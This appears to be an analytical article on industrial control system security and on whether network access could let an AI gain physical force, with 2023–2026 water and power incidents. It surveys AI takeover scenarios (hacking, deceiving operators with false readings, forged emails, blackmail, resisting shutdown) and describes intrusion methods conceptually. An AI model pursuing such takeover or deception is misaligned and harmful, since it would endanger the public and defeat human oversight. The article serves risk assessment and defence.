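# Hacking Industrial Systems, Power Grids, Vehicles and Robots: How Much Physical Force Could an AI Gain from Network Access?

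## How computers control machines in industry

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and runs physical equipment. It opens valves in refineries, switches circuit breakers in substations and regulates the air in hospitals. Office computers are information technology (IT), which produces data. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and door-access systems among the kinds of OT. An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that together run a physical process, such as refining oil or treating sewage.

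Early operational technology (OT) ran on specialised hardware, was not connected to other networks, and had little in common with office computing. Owners later connected it to their corporate networks and the internet so that head office could see production figures and engineers could make repairs remotely. Some writers on AI risk argue that, because of these connections, an AI system with only network access could take control of machines and use them to exert physical force. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how machines receive commands.

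### A pump and a tank

In an illustrative example, a town stores its drinking water in a tank that is five metres deep and holds 100 cubic metres per metre of depth. The town uses 50 cubic metres an hour, and a pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour when it runs. An operator has set the control system to maintain a level of four metres, called the set point.

A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and controls motors, valves or switches. This tank's program starts the pump when the level falls half a metre below the set point and stops it when the level returns to the set point. At 3.5 metres, the PLC switches on the pump's motor. The motor is the actuator, the device that turns a signal into physical action. Water now enters the tank twice as fast as the town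 uses it. After an hour the sensor reads four metres, the PLC stops the pump, and the level begins to fall again.

Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's output changes the quantity its sensor measures. An open-loop controller would follow fixed settings, such as running the pump from midnight until noon whatever the water level. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, describes the PLC's work as a repeated scan in which it reads the inputs, evaluates the logic and sends new commands to the actuators. Control loops take from milliseconds to minutes per cycle, according to Stouffer and colleagues. The tank's PLC can therefore recompute its command to the pump many times before the water level visibly changes.

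### The networks around the loop

The loop can run unattended, but people still need to supervise it. An operator screen in the town's control room shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms. The operator can also use the screen to change the set point or start and stop the pump.

A utility with dozens of tanks spread over a county needs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that lets operators monitor and command equipment at one or many sites. A server in the control centre polls each site for data at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and sends new set points when operators want to change them. The PLC at each site controls the equipment. If the link to the control centre fails, a PLC with its own program and sensor can keep filling its tank using the last settings it received, but operators at the centre can't see the level.

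Other computers can also reach the control loop. Engineers write and load the PLC's program from a workstation. The corporate network uses data from the plant, and in one example layout from Stouffer and colleagues, it connects to every control centre. Suppliers often have remote access so that a specialist can diagnose a faulty pump without travelling to the plant.

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) treats remote access as a major weakness in operational technology (OT) because it opens a way into old and insecure networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the paper with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, and the agencies accept that operators of widely scattered equipment may need remote access. Intruders have come in through vendors' connections and software updates. Where a company uses the same passwords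 or accounts for its office and its plant, someone who breaks into the office network can get into the plant's network too. Some owners leave controllers directly reachable from the internet.

### What an intruder could alter, and what lies outside the network

The simplest change an intruder could make after reaching the tank's PLC, or the server that sends it set points, is to command the pump to stop. This may have very little effect, because a program in automatic operation computes its own command at the next scan and can restart the motor immediately.

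A changed set point lasts longer. If the intruder raises it from four metres to six in a five-metre tank, the original program, still working as written, will keep the pump on because the water can never reach six metres. The water reaches the rim two hours after it passes four metres. An intruder with enough access could instead replace the program and run the pump on any schedule. An intruder could also change the alarm thresholds.

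The operator's screen shows whatever number arrives over the network, so an intruder can falsify the reading. A steady false reading of 3.8 metres would keep the operator from noticing an overflow. A false reading of one metre might be worse, since it could lead the operator to start the pump by hand and cause the overflow. Stouffer and colleagues warn that false information can be used both to hide a change and to provoke a wrong response. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, paired altered commands with false readings. An intruder can also block the messages. Engineers speak of loss of view when operators cannot see the process and loss of control when they cannot command it.

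Messages sent to the PLC cannot change the pump's motor or the walls of the tank. The pump's size and power limit it to 100 cubic metres an hour. Whatever the PLC's output, an overflow pipe carries off excess water, a fuse melts when too much current passes through it, and a relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring.

Stouffer and colleagues ask owners to account for non-digital parts when they estimate what an attack could do. Thermometers, pressure gauges and simple alarms let operators see the real state of a process when the screens are dead or wrong. Hand-operated valves and breaker switches work without the control system, and mechanical governors, regulators and rupture discs (plates that burst at a set pressure) keep a process within bounds without any software. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch, which only someone on site can turn. The handbook advises leaving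 it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

A person at the pump can read a dial, cut the power or open a valve, but people are slower than automatic controls and may first have to travel to a remote site. Mechanical limits also protect the equipment more than the service it provides. For example, an overflow pipe keeps a tank from overfilling but can't supply water to a town whose pump has stopped.

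### Safety systems, relays, segmentation and manual operation

Engineers add further protections between the control program and the machinery itself. Several of these contain computers, so an intruder could reach some of them.

A safety system is a set of sensors and controllers that shuts a process down when it nears a dangerous state. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites typically have one. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in the controls could not disable the shutdown. But some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in a single device.

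A protective relay disconnects electrical equipment when it senses a fault, such as a short circuit. It uses its own measurements and local settings, so it doesn't need a command from the control centre. Older relays are electromechanical, but many modern ones are small computers that exchange data with a SCADA server over a network.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. A firewall between the office and plant networks filters the traffic between them. A data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, can send the tank's readings to the office and let nothing back. CISA and its partners rank segmentation among the most effective protections in OT, but warn that an air gap (complete physical separation) can fail if someone connects the separated networks, and a firewall can fail if its access rules are too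 loose.

Manual operation means running equipment by hand, on site, without the networked control system. Stouffer and colleagues recommend designing systems that can step down gradually from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to no automation. One worker with a switch and a gauge can run the tank manually. Other processes need corrections too fast and regular for people to make reliably, so operators may have to shut them down instead.

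### Why OT differs from office IT

A water utility cannot replace its controllers every few years or restart them whenever an update arrives, as an office can with its laptops. Stouffer and colleagues write that IT components typically last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, and that a whole OT system can last more than 20. A plant may therefore depend on hardware and operating systems that their makers no longer support.

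Patching, the installation of software corrections, is difficult for a related reason. Many processes run continuously, and an update may require stopping them. Owners have to plan such outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the owner need to test the change first, because an error in the new software could stop a pump or open a valve. Restarting a device, the usual remedy in IT, is often unacceptable. CISA warns that even an ordinary network scan for weaknesses may knock an old controller offline. Some vendors withdraw support if the customer installs another company's security software. An owner may therefore have sound operational reasons to leave a known flaw in place for months, during which an intruder could still exploit it.

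The difference that matters most to an intruder is whether a system checks who is sending it commands. When an employee logs in to a bank's website, the browser uses cryptography to check that the site is genuine, and the bank asks for a password or code before giving access to the account. Most OT networks, according to CISA, operate without authentication (a check on who sent a message) or encryption. A controller on such a network may act on any correctly formed command from any machine that can reach it. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of OT products, also lists weak authentication, default passwords and limited logging as common faults. Limited logging makes it harder to work out afterwards what an intruder did.

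Secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades, according to CISA guidance of February 2026 quoted by MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that the agency interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals, for that guidance. The article also cites Joe Saunders, head of the security firm RunSafe, who believes the secure options remain too costly, complex or fragile for wide use. Saunders sells an alternative, but the government describes similar obstacles. Encryption can delay time-critical messages, an expired digital certificate could halt a working plant, and installers often switch off the secure features so that new equipment will work with old. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance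 for Owners and Operators*, a notice from the water industry's security information exchange, predicts that the insecure protocols will remain a problem for decades because the devices last so long.

### Access to a controller and control of a process

If a controller accepts commands from anyone, an attacker only needs to reach its network to send it commands. In *Will CISA Recommend Securing ICS*, Peterson (2022), an OT security specialist writing about a set of attack tools that could take over industrial devices, argues that "Access to OT equals compromise" because the devices and their protocols are insecure by design. Peterson adds that what an attacker can then do depends on the physical process and on their skill in engineering and automation, much more than on their skill in hacking.

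Zhou and colleagues describe three ways a controller can accept a value from an intruder and still leave the process unharmed: the value may have no bearing on the process, the control program may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last. At the tank, the intruder may write to a part of the PLC's memory that the pump's program never reads. Two PLCs can store the same pump command differently, as a named item on one and a numbered slot on the other, so experience with one installation does not fully carry over to the next. If the intruder finds the right item and switches off the motor, the program may switch it back on at the next scan. Or the motor may stay off for a full minute, but in that time the town's water use lowers the level in the tank by less than a centimetre.

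An intruder who reads a value back from the PLC learns that the controller stored it, but needs a trustworthy reading of the water level to know whether the pump has stopped for long enough to matter. The intruder also needs process knowledge, which is enough understanding of a particular plant's physics and equipment to predict what a command will do. This knowledge is hard to get even for people who are entitled to it. Stouffer and colleagues note that control system specialists often have to consult process specialists to work out the physical effects of a change in OT.

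Four metres of water in the tank lasts the town eight hours, so an intruder who wants to cut off the supply must keep the pump off for that long. In that time, the control program could restart the pump on any scan, an operator could notice the falling level on the gauge, and a worker could drive out and start the motor by hand.

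## The claim that network access would give an AI physical force

Keeping one town's pump off for eight hours would be hard enough for an intruder, and writers who fear that an AI could overpower humanity imagine something far larger. The AI they describe is software running on someone else's computers, so every scenario needs a step in which it gains a way to move physical objects. Taking over machines through a network is one possible step, though it is seldom the main one in the best-known texts.

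### What the best-known texts rely on

In the oldest of these texts, an AI gains physical force through new technology. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 as a book chapter, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. In its scenario, an AI learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs, emails orders for the matching DNA to commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception to get one person to mix what arrives by post. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. Perhaps a week after learning to design proteins, the AI has "rapid infrastructure", Yudkowsky's term for tools that act on the world quickly and on a large scale. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with such tools would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. By the same reasoning, it would hardly need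 to seize a power station.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes hacking in a list of "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The list also includes planning, manipulating people, inventing technology and improving the AI's own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. Bostrom accepts that an AI might break into existing weapons systems, but suspects this would be needlessly slow compared with building its own molecular machinery.

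Other writers mainly emphasize people and money. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky 2022) sets superhuman intelligence aside and argues from the number of AIs that could run at once. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

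People could still stop those copies by switching off the servers, so in Karnofsky's scenario they look for a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit human allies to rent it, deceive the company whose computers they run on, or defend some territory with drones that people had already put under AI control. From there they could win by building military equipment, by developing something like a bioweapon, or by breaking into computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment.

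*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum article, was written to answer people who think an AI without a body is harmless, but infrastructure and robots play only a small part in it. It assumes an AI with expert human skills and superhuman speed, and lists strategies such a system could use. Most involve breaking into computers, earning or stealing money, impersonating people, and bribing or blackmailing them. Failing infrastructure appears mainly as a way to distract society while the AI pursues its real plan. Robots come near the end, among the more speculative strategies, because the AI would first need human workers and research facilities to build them. The fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also relies largely on money, copied software, human helpers and an engineered virus.

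Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) sets a lower bar for disaster. It asks when an AI could gain enough of an advantage to threaten a catastrophe, which it defines as serious harm worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An attack on that scale would count even if the AI destroyed itself in the process. An AI without general superintelligence could still be dangerous if it had a "crucial capability", such as social manipulation, biological warfare or cyberwarfare, which are Sotala's main examples. On this view, cyberattacks on infrastructure matter for the damage they do, even if the attacker never takes power.

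Infrastructure plays its strongest role in MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), which involves no break-in. It is an essay by a single author for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. The essay predicts that owners will give AI systems control of power grids, finance and other essential services because the systems work better than people do. An investment firm that checks every trade its AI suggests will lose to one that follows the AI blindly, and the essay expects the same pressure in most industries. Removing the AI later would be costly and unpopular. Electricity was already hard to switch off in 1931, when the US government considered cutting the country's supply for two minutes in tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute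 dimming of lights.

An AI in that position would have valid passwords, the plant's own data and staff who expected to carry out its instructions. The essay's main example of an AI managing physical equipment is much narrower. In 2016 Google used a system from its DeepMind laboratory to manage energy use in its data centers and cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This shows that owners will delegate a physical process when it saves money. It is weak evidence that they will also give up the ability to override the AI, and it does not indicate what an AI could seize from owners who had delegated nothing.

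### A request for concrete mechanisms

The version of the claim in which an AI seizes the machines appears most plainly in an online debate. The 2014 LessWrong post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers, on MIRI's behalf, how an AI could use an internet-connected computer to gain control of substantial physical resources. It quoted Yudkowsky's protein story and asked for alternatives that ordinary scientists would find plausible within 15 years, preferably with little advanced nanotechnology.

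One reader called "recursive computer security breakage" the most likely route. The AI breaks into some computers through a known flaw and searches them for passwords and other ways into more computers. Eventually it reaches a large software company and sends itself out in an update, until it can control nearly every computer. It then uses them to think, to suppress news of its existence and to operate factory robots. The reader explains in some detail how the AI spreads, but doesn't say what the robots could make or who would bring them parts.

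The commenters disagreed about Stuxnet in the same way. One thought that "Stuxnet-like technology" would let a superintelligence take over aircraft electronics, robotic factories, manufacturing orders and shipping, and that staff would carry out the false orders without much thought. Another pointed out that Stuxnet had reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, and that "causing such damage is far from taking useful control of important infrastructure." Nobody could have used it to make Iran's nuclear programme build weapons and launch them at Iran's own defences.

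A sceptic then asked whether the US National Security Agency could take over the world. The agency already had thousands of skilled staff, enormous computing power and secret ways into many systems, and the sceptic doubted that these would be enough for an AI if they were not enough for the agency. Defenders of the scenario replied that the agency cannot multiply its staff by taking over more computers, and that its staff would refuse orders too far from its mission. These differences are real and match Karnofsky's concern with numbers, but they concern how many obedient workers the attacker has. They don't explain how those workers could use a factory's controls to make it do more than its machinery can.

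Some readers doubted the whole exercise. One wanted at least a couple of pages on the assumed technology and the AI's energy and computing needs before any analysis began. A member of MIRI's leadership objected that such stories give people a false sense of understanding by drawing attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios, though a colleague replied that he had asked for the post. The thread is a useful record of proposals and replies, but it contains no tests of the proposals.

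### The argument as four premises

Put together from these scattered versions, the argument that network access could give an AI lasting physical force has four premises:

1. The AI can enter a large number of networks.
2. Those networks command machines.
3. The commands have large physical effects.
4. The effects last, or build on one another, until the AI no longer needs people.

The first premise is about computer security, and most of the forum's detail was about it. The second depends on how each owner has connected the plant. An AI could enter every computer in a company's offices and still be unable to send commands to the plant because a data diode separates the two. The third depends on physics and equipment, including overflow pipes, relief valves and relays that a network message may not be able to change.

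The fourth premise requires effects that "compound", meaning that they give the AI the means to produce more. A seized factory would qualify if it made robots that could run a second factory. A blackout would not, unless the AI could use the confusion to gain something durable, and in the meantime the AI would itself need electricity and repairs. With the headquarters he describes, Karnofsky tries to satisfy this premise mostly through property, money and human allies.

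All four premises must hold for an AI to gain lasting force by this route. Arguments about AI risk in general don't depend on a single route. Sotala stresses that any one of several paths to disaster would be enough, and *Memetic Judo #2* tells readers who reject some of its levers to consider the rest. If the infrastructure argument fails, the versions based on proteins, persuasion and money could therefore still hold. But they would not support the infrastructure argument, since an AI that wins by hiring people has not shown that network commands are a source of force.

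### Four uses of a seized machine

Much of the disagreement on the forum arose because commenters had different uses of machines in mind. *Disruption* means stopping machines, as when an intruder keeps the town's pump off. *Destruction* means breaking them, such as by ruining the pump's motor. *Coercion* means threatening to do either unless the town gives the intruder something. *Operation* means making machines do useful work for the intruder. Each use depends on the four premises in a different way.

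| Use | Access and command | Physical effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Ability to stop machines, at many sites if the aim is a wide outage | Loss of a service | For as long as the outage is useful to the intruder |
| Destruction | Ability to drive equipment past its limits despite its protections | Damage that remains after the intruder has gone | Until the owner repairs or replaces the equipment |
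| Coercion | Enough access to make a threat believable | Harm that the victim fears more than giving in | Until the victim has done what the intruder wants |
| Operation | Continuing control of each machine the work requires | Useful output, such as computer chips or weapons | Indefinitely, with fuel, materials and repairs |

Disruption is the easiest attack for an intruder, because almost any plant has some command that stops it. It also gives an attacker the least, since an AI that blacked out a city would have no more machines working for it than before. The AI could benefit only indirectly, by delaying a response or through the distraction that *Memetic Judo #2* describes.

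Destruction needs more process knowledge, since the intruder must know which conditions will break the equipment and whether a separate protection system will act first. The intruder does not have to keep its access afterward, because removing the malware won't repair a broken motor. But destroyed equipment is also useless to the attacker, and an AI that broke the grid could cut off its own power. This matters much less for the kind of AI Sotala considers, which might do catastrophic damage without surviving it.

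Coercion comes closest to turning the ability to break things into the ability to get things done, because frightened victims do the work. One commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* cited a character in the novel *Dune* who says that whoever can destroy a thing controls it, and gave the example of an AI that hides deadly pathogens around the world and demands obedience. Another replied that the blackmail might work until the rest of the world organised a credible counter-threat.

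Threatening machinery also alerts its owner, who can then look for the intrusion, disconnect the controls and send someone to run the machinery by hand. Coercion through infrastructure therefore works best where disconnection would be intolerable or would come too late. Karnofsky describes a more stable form of threat, in which an AI headquarters becomes dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. That threat would rest on weapons and allies the AI actually had, so cutting its network access would not remove it.

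The claim that an AI could operate industrial systems depends on the strongest version of every premise. Stopping a pump may take one command, but running a factory takes thousands of correct ones, along with deliveries, electricity and people to clear jams. Only operation could free an AI from needing people, yet Stuxnet supports this use least. One commenter thought an AI might use existing robots to keep power and communications running in a few selected areas, but accepted that rebuilding enough industry to make new processors and robots would take "an awfully long time". That plan also assumes that people are no longer a threat, so something other than the robots would have to defeat them first.

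### Interlocks, crews and a cleverer attacker

kleinbl00, a commenter on the forum Hubski, made the early engineering objection in a thread that ran after Bostrom's book had come out. Suppose that an AI controls every automated system at San Onofre, a nuclear power station in California. According to kleinbl00 it could still do little, because the mechanical interlocks (devices that physically prevent an unsafe action) are not automated. Hundreds of people work at such a plant, and when they see that the network is compromised they will conclude that they "can't trust the computer today" and carry on without it. Refineries and pumping stations are likewise full of large valves and breakers that people turn by hand.

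To show how many people it takes to run industrial plants, kleinbl00 linked to pictures of a sewage works, a refinery and a coal-fired power station and told readers to count the cars in the car parks. In this account, industry has many instruments but much less autonomy. Stuxnet worked at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment site, because centrifuges need computer control, but even there the plant did not explode and the grid stayed up. kleinbl00 added that the world did not end when 55 million people lost power for half a day.

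In the same thread, kleinbl00's opponent, hyperflare, had suggested that an AI could start by capturing an automated factory. kleinbl00 replied that a Toyota plant has dies and castings for Toyota parts and depends on components from other factories, so an AI that controlled its robots would have a machine for assembling Toyotas. hyperflare answered that the AI could take over a factory that makes industrial robots and order the materials through logistics software it had also captured. A robot factory is a better choice, but it requires the AI to control more things. Every supplier has its own machines, staff and stocks, and any of them can fail to deliver.

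hyperflare argued that a far more capable attacker would plan for both the interlocks and the crews. It could show the operators false readings so they wouldn't know that the computer could no longer be trusted. It could attack every plant at once and succeed at a few. If a valve had no motor, it could forge an email from the manager telling a worker to turn it. hyperflare compared humans trying to predict such an attacker to deer trying to imagine the traps and industrial slaughter that humans could devise. kleinbl00 accepted the comparison but replied that a person alone in a forest full of deer has no tools, and that the deer grow wary while the person makes them.

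Both sides are partly right. kleinbl00 generalised from large, well-staffed plants, and many remote sites have nobody present. Where a process cannot be run manually, a crew that distrusts the computer has to shut the process down, which is what an attacker seeking disruption wants. But a crew can still check for false readings using any gauges that do not depend on the network.

The reply that a more capable AI would overcome these obstacles is harder to assess because, as a critic in the 2014 debate complained, "intelligence" left undefined can be used to counter every objection. Another participant proposed a usable limit: an AI that has every skill any human has ever had, never tires or makes mistakes, and can do any number of tasks at once. Such an AI could do the work of an expert control engineer at every plant in the world, so a shortage of experts would not hold it back. It would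 still have to find out how each plant was wired, and it could not send a motor more current than the fuse allows.

With the forged email, the reply has moved far from the original claim. If the AI needs a worker to turn the valve, its force comes from persuading the worker, as it does in most of the scenarios that Karnofsky and *Memetic Judo #2* describe. The worker may well obey a convincing message once. But the AI needs another worker or another lie for its next instruction, and a phone call to the real manager can end the deception and get the valve closed again.

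## Reaching industrial controllers from the internet

The first premise, that an AI could enter many networks, has more evidence than the other three. Human intruders have been getting into the networks of water utilities, pipelines and power plants for years, often with little effort. Hammer, a blogger who collects government records on the subject, concludes that every confirmed cyber incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with something left open, such as a shared password or a remote login nobody had switched off.

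### Two ways in

Some intruders connect straight to a controller that its owner has left exposed to the internet. A utility with a pump station miles from its office may fit a cellular modem to the station's PLC so the operator can check the pump from home. Without a firewall or gateway between the modem and the PLC, strangers can reach the PLC too. Many owners never change the factory password, which is easy to find or guess.

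Utilities have practical reasons for connecting their equipment. Hammer writes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. But Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept such technology out of his own system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

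An owner may not know the connection exists. In an alert to water utilities, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or system integrators (contractors who assemble control systems) may have installed modems that appear in no records. A contractor may also give many customers the same setup, so a method that works on one is likely to work on the others.

Other intruders start in an office network or a supplier's connection and then move into OT. In February 2020, ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, spread from a US gas company's office network into its control network and encrypted the screens that operators watched. According to Hammer's summary of CISA's account, the ransomware never affected the controllers and the company never lost control of the pipeline. The company still shut the pipeline for about two days because operators could no longer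 monitor the process. A year later, intruders used an old remote-access account to attack Colonial Pipeline's business systems, and that company also stopped its pipeline, as a precaution.

In both cases the owner stopped the pipeline, so the intruders did not need to know how it worked. But they also could not control the pumps and valves, and the owner could restart the pipeline when ready.

### What the counts of exposed devices measure

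Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells security data, published the newest worldwide count in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). It found roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control system hosts, meaning devices that answer at an internet address. Its 2024 count, as reported in SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*, was more than 145,000. Bitsight, another security firm, detected an average of about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). The firms count differently, so the difference between their totals does not show a trend. Neither firm's figures suggest that exposure is growing quickly, and Bitsight's earlier projection of 200,000 did not come true.

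Counts of controllers exposed to the internet vary widely, even for a single manufacturer. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* compares counts for Rockwell Automation, whose controllers intruders attacked in July 2026. The security firm Censys found 4,148 worldwide on 30 July, while Flare, also a security firm, found 1,610 over the same period. Flare considers neither figure wrong and attributes the gap to choices of method that the firms seldom state.

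Some of the exposed devices are honeypots, decoys that researchers and defenders set up to imitate real controllers so they can attract and study intruders. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper about AI systems that attack honeypots, cites a census of about 150,000 exposed industrial systems in which roughly one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. Scanning services try to filter out the decoys, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) cautions that they probably miss some decoys and exclude some real devices.

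A real device may also control nothing important. A PLC that only reports the depth of a tank counts the same as one that doses chemicals, and one plant may account for several devices in the total. After the July attacks, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the effect on each victim depended on whether the PLC monitored or controlled equipment, what it was used for, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An internet scan doesn't show whether staff can do that, or whether a relief valve would act anyway.

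The counts also leave out controllers that an intruder could reach only through an office network or a vendor. The figure of 134,000 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of machines open to attack. The counts are better evidence that the problem is hard to fix, because about 70% of the hosts in Censys's count are on consumer and mobile networks. Registration records for those networks often name the telecommunications company instead of the equipment's owner, so researchers who find an exposed controller may not know whom to warn.

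### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

In November 2023, intruders reached a controller at a booster station that pumps water to two townships outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. According to Censys' *Research Report* (2024), it belonged to a system that monitored water pressure, and the intruders replaced its display with an anti-Israel message. Operators took the unit offline and ran the station by hand.

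Aliquippa was one site in a larger campaign against a single Israeli-made brand of controller. US agencies counted at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems, and attributed the attacks to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, adds that the group replaced the programs on these controllers with its own code, which was still turning up in 2026.

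In January 2024, intruders guessed the password to a control screen that a vendor ran for the town of Muleshoe, Texas, and made a storage tank overflow for about 30 to 45 minutes. The US Treasury blamed the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that the security firm Mandiant has linked to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking unit. In the example town with the five-metre tank, 45 minutes of overflow would waste less than 38 cubic metres, about as much as the town uses in the same time, and leave the tank full.

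### The campaign against US water systems in July 2026

A much wider wave of attacks began in Minnesota on 26 July 2026. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA said in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, some of which had degraded water operations. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes a later CISA statement that intruders had targeted "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector during July, commonly PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem.

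CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its higher number of states. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities, but CISA referred to systems. One utility can own several systems, and an intruder can target a system without stopping anything.

The intruders used a crude method, logging in to exposed PLCs and changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Operators could no longer see the equipment through the network, and some of it stopped working. The security firm Forescout thinks the intruders could have done all this without exploiting a software flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). By taking a controller off its network, the intruders probably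 also lost their own connection to it, so they had little chance of using the machine for anything else.

Victims told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and a utility may tell customers to boil their water before drinking it. CISA said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived one Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a local storage tank. According to McLaughlin, workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. As in the example town, stored water and manual control limited the disruption the intruders could cause.

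The worst case was in Georgia, where intruders locked out the operators of a pump station and shut it down. Water pressure dropped, and Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice. Musheno (2026) graded the attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. Only the Georgia attack received a grade as high as medium, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

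Intruders had gone further at some sites earlier in the year. The FBI, CISA and other agencies describe attacks since at least March 2026 on PLCs at water, energy and government facilities. The intruders copied the controllers' programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a process could become unsafe without warning to its operators. At one site, the intruders left most of the program working but overrode the part that kept the process within safe limits. These changes were more serious than changing a password because they removed some of the protections that limit what a bad command can do. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss, though the agencies report no explosion or injury.

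The agencies attribute that earlier campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. They last updated their advisory on 22 July, four days before the wave in Minnesota, so their attribution does not cover those attacks. In their notice of 30 July, the FBI and EPA blame only "malicious cyber actors". US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* also raises the possibility that middle-ranking Iranian operators acted without orders because the war had damaged the leadership's communications.

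More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal suspects that the attackers chose the state for its prominence in that year's US elections. A simpler possible explanation is that one contractor set up many of the systems in a similar way. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar networks set up by third parties, and Forescout found that 19 of the 22 exposed Rockwell controllers in the affected cities used the same mobile carrier. This explanation remains a guess, because Forescout could not confirm that intruders had compromised any of the 22. If it is right, the number of sites an intruder can reach depends partly on how many customers one contractor has.

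### The British generator

A small gas-fired generator in Britain also went offline for four days in July 2026. The Telegraph, which first reported the outage, blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian government. The British government confirmed the incident but did not name the plant or attribute the attack to anyone, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026).

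The national electricity supply did not noticeably change. Britain has dozens of small plants that run only when demand is high, many of them for a few hours a week, so this one may have lost very little running time in its four days offline. A government source quoted by Ynet called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Late in 2025, suspected Russian hackers had targeted a far larger part of Poland's energy system.

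Ynet reports that staff spent the four days working to restore the plant, compared with a couple of hours in Braham. James Griffiths, a consultant who used to advise the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that nobody has released details of how the attack happened. This makes the two recovery times hard to compare, because the staff may have had to repair equipment, or may only have reloaded software and checked that the intruders had gone.

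Some harm remains after the owner regains control. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* describes an attack, also with suspected links to Iran, in which intruders heated hundreds of supermarket refrigerators in Europe to as much as 49 degrees Celsius and damaged the food inside. The intruders did not have to break the refrigerators to do this, and the shops could replace the food by ordering more.

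### Access that nobody has used

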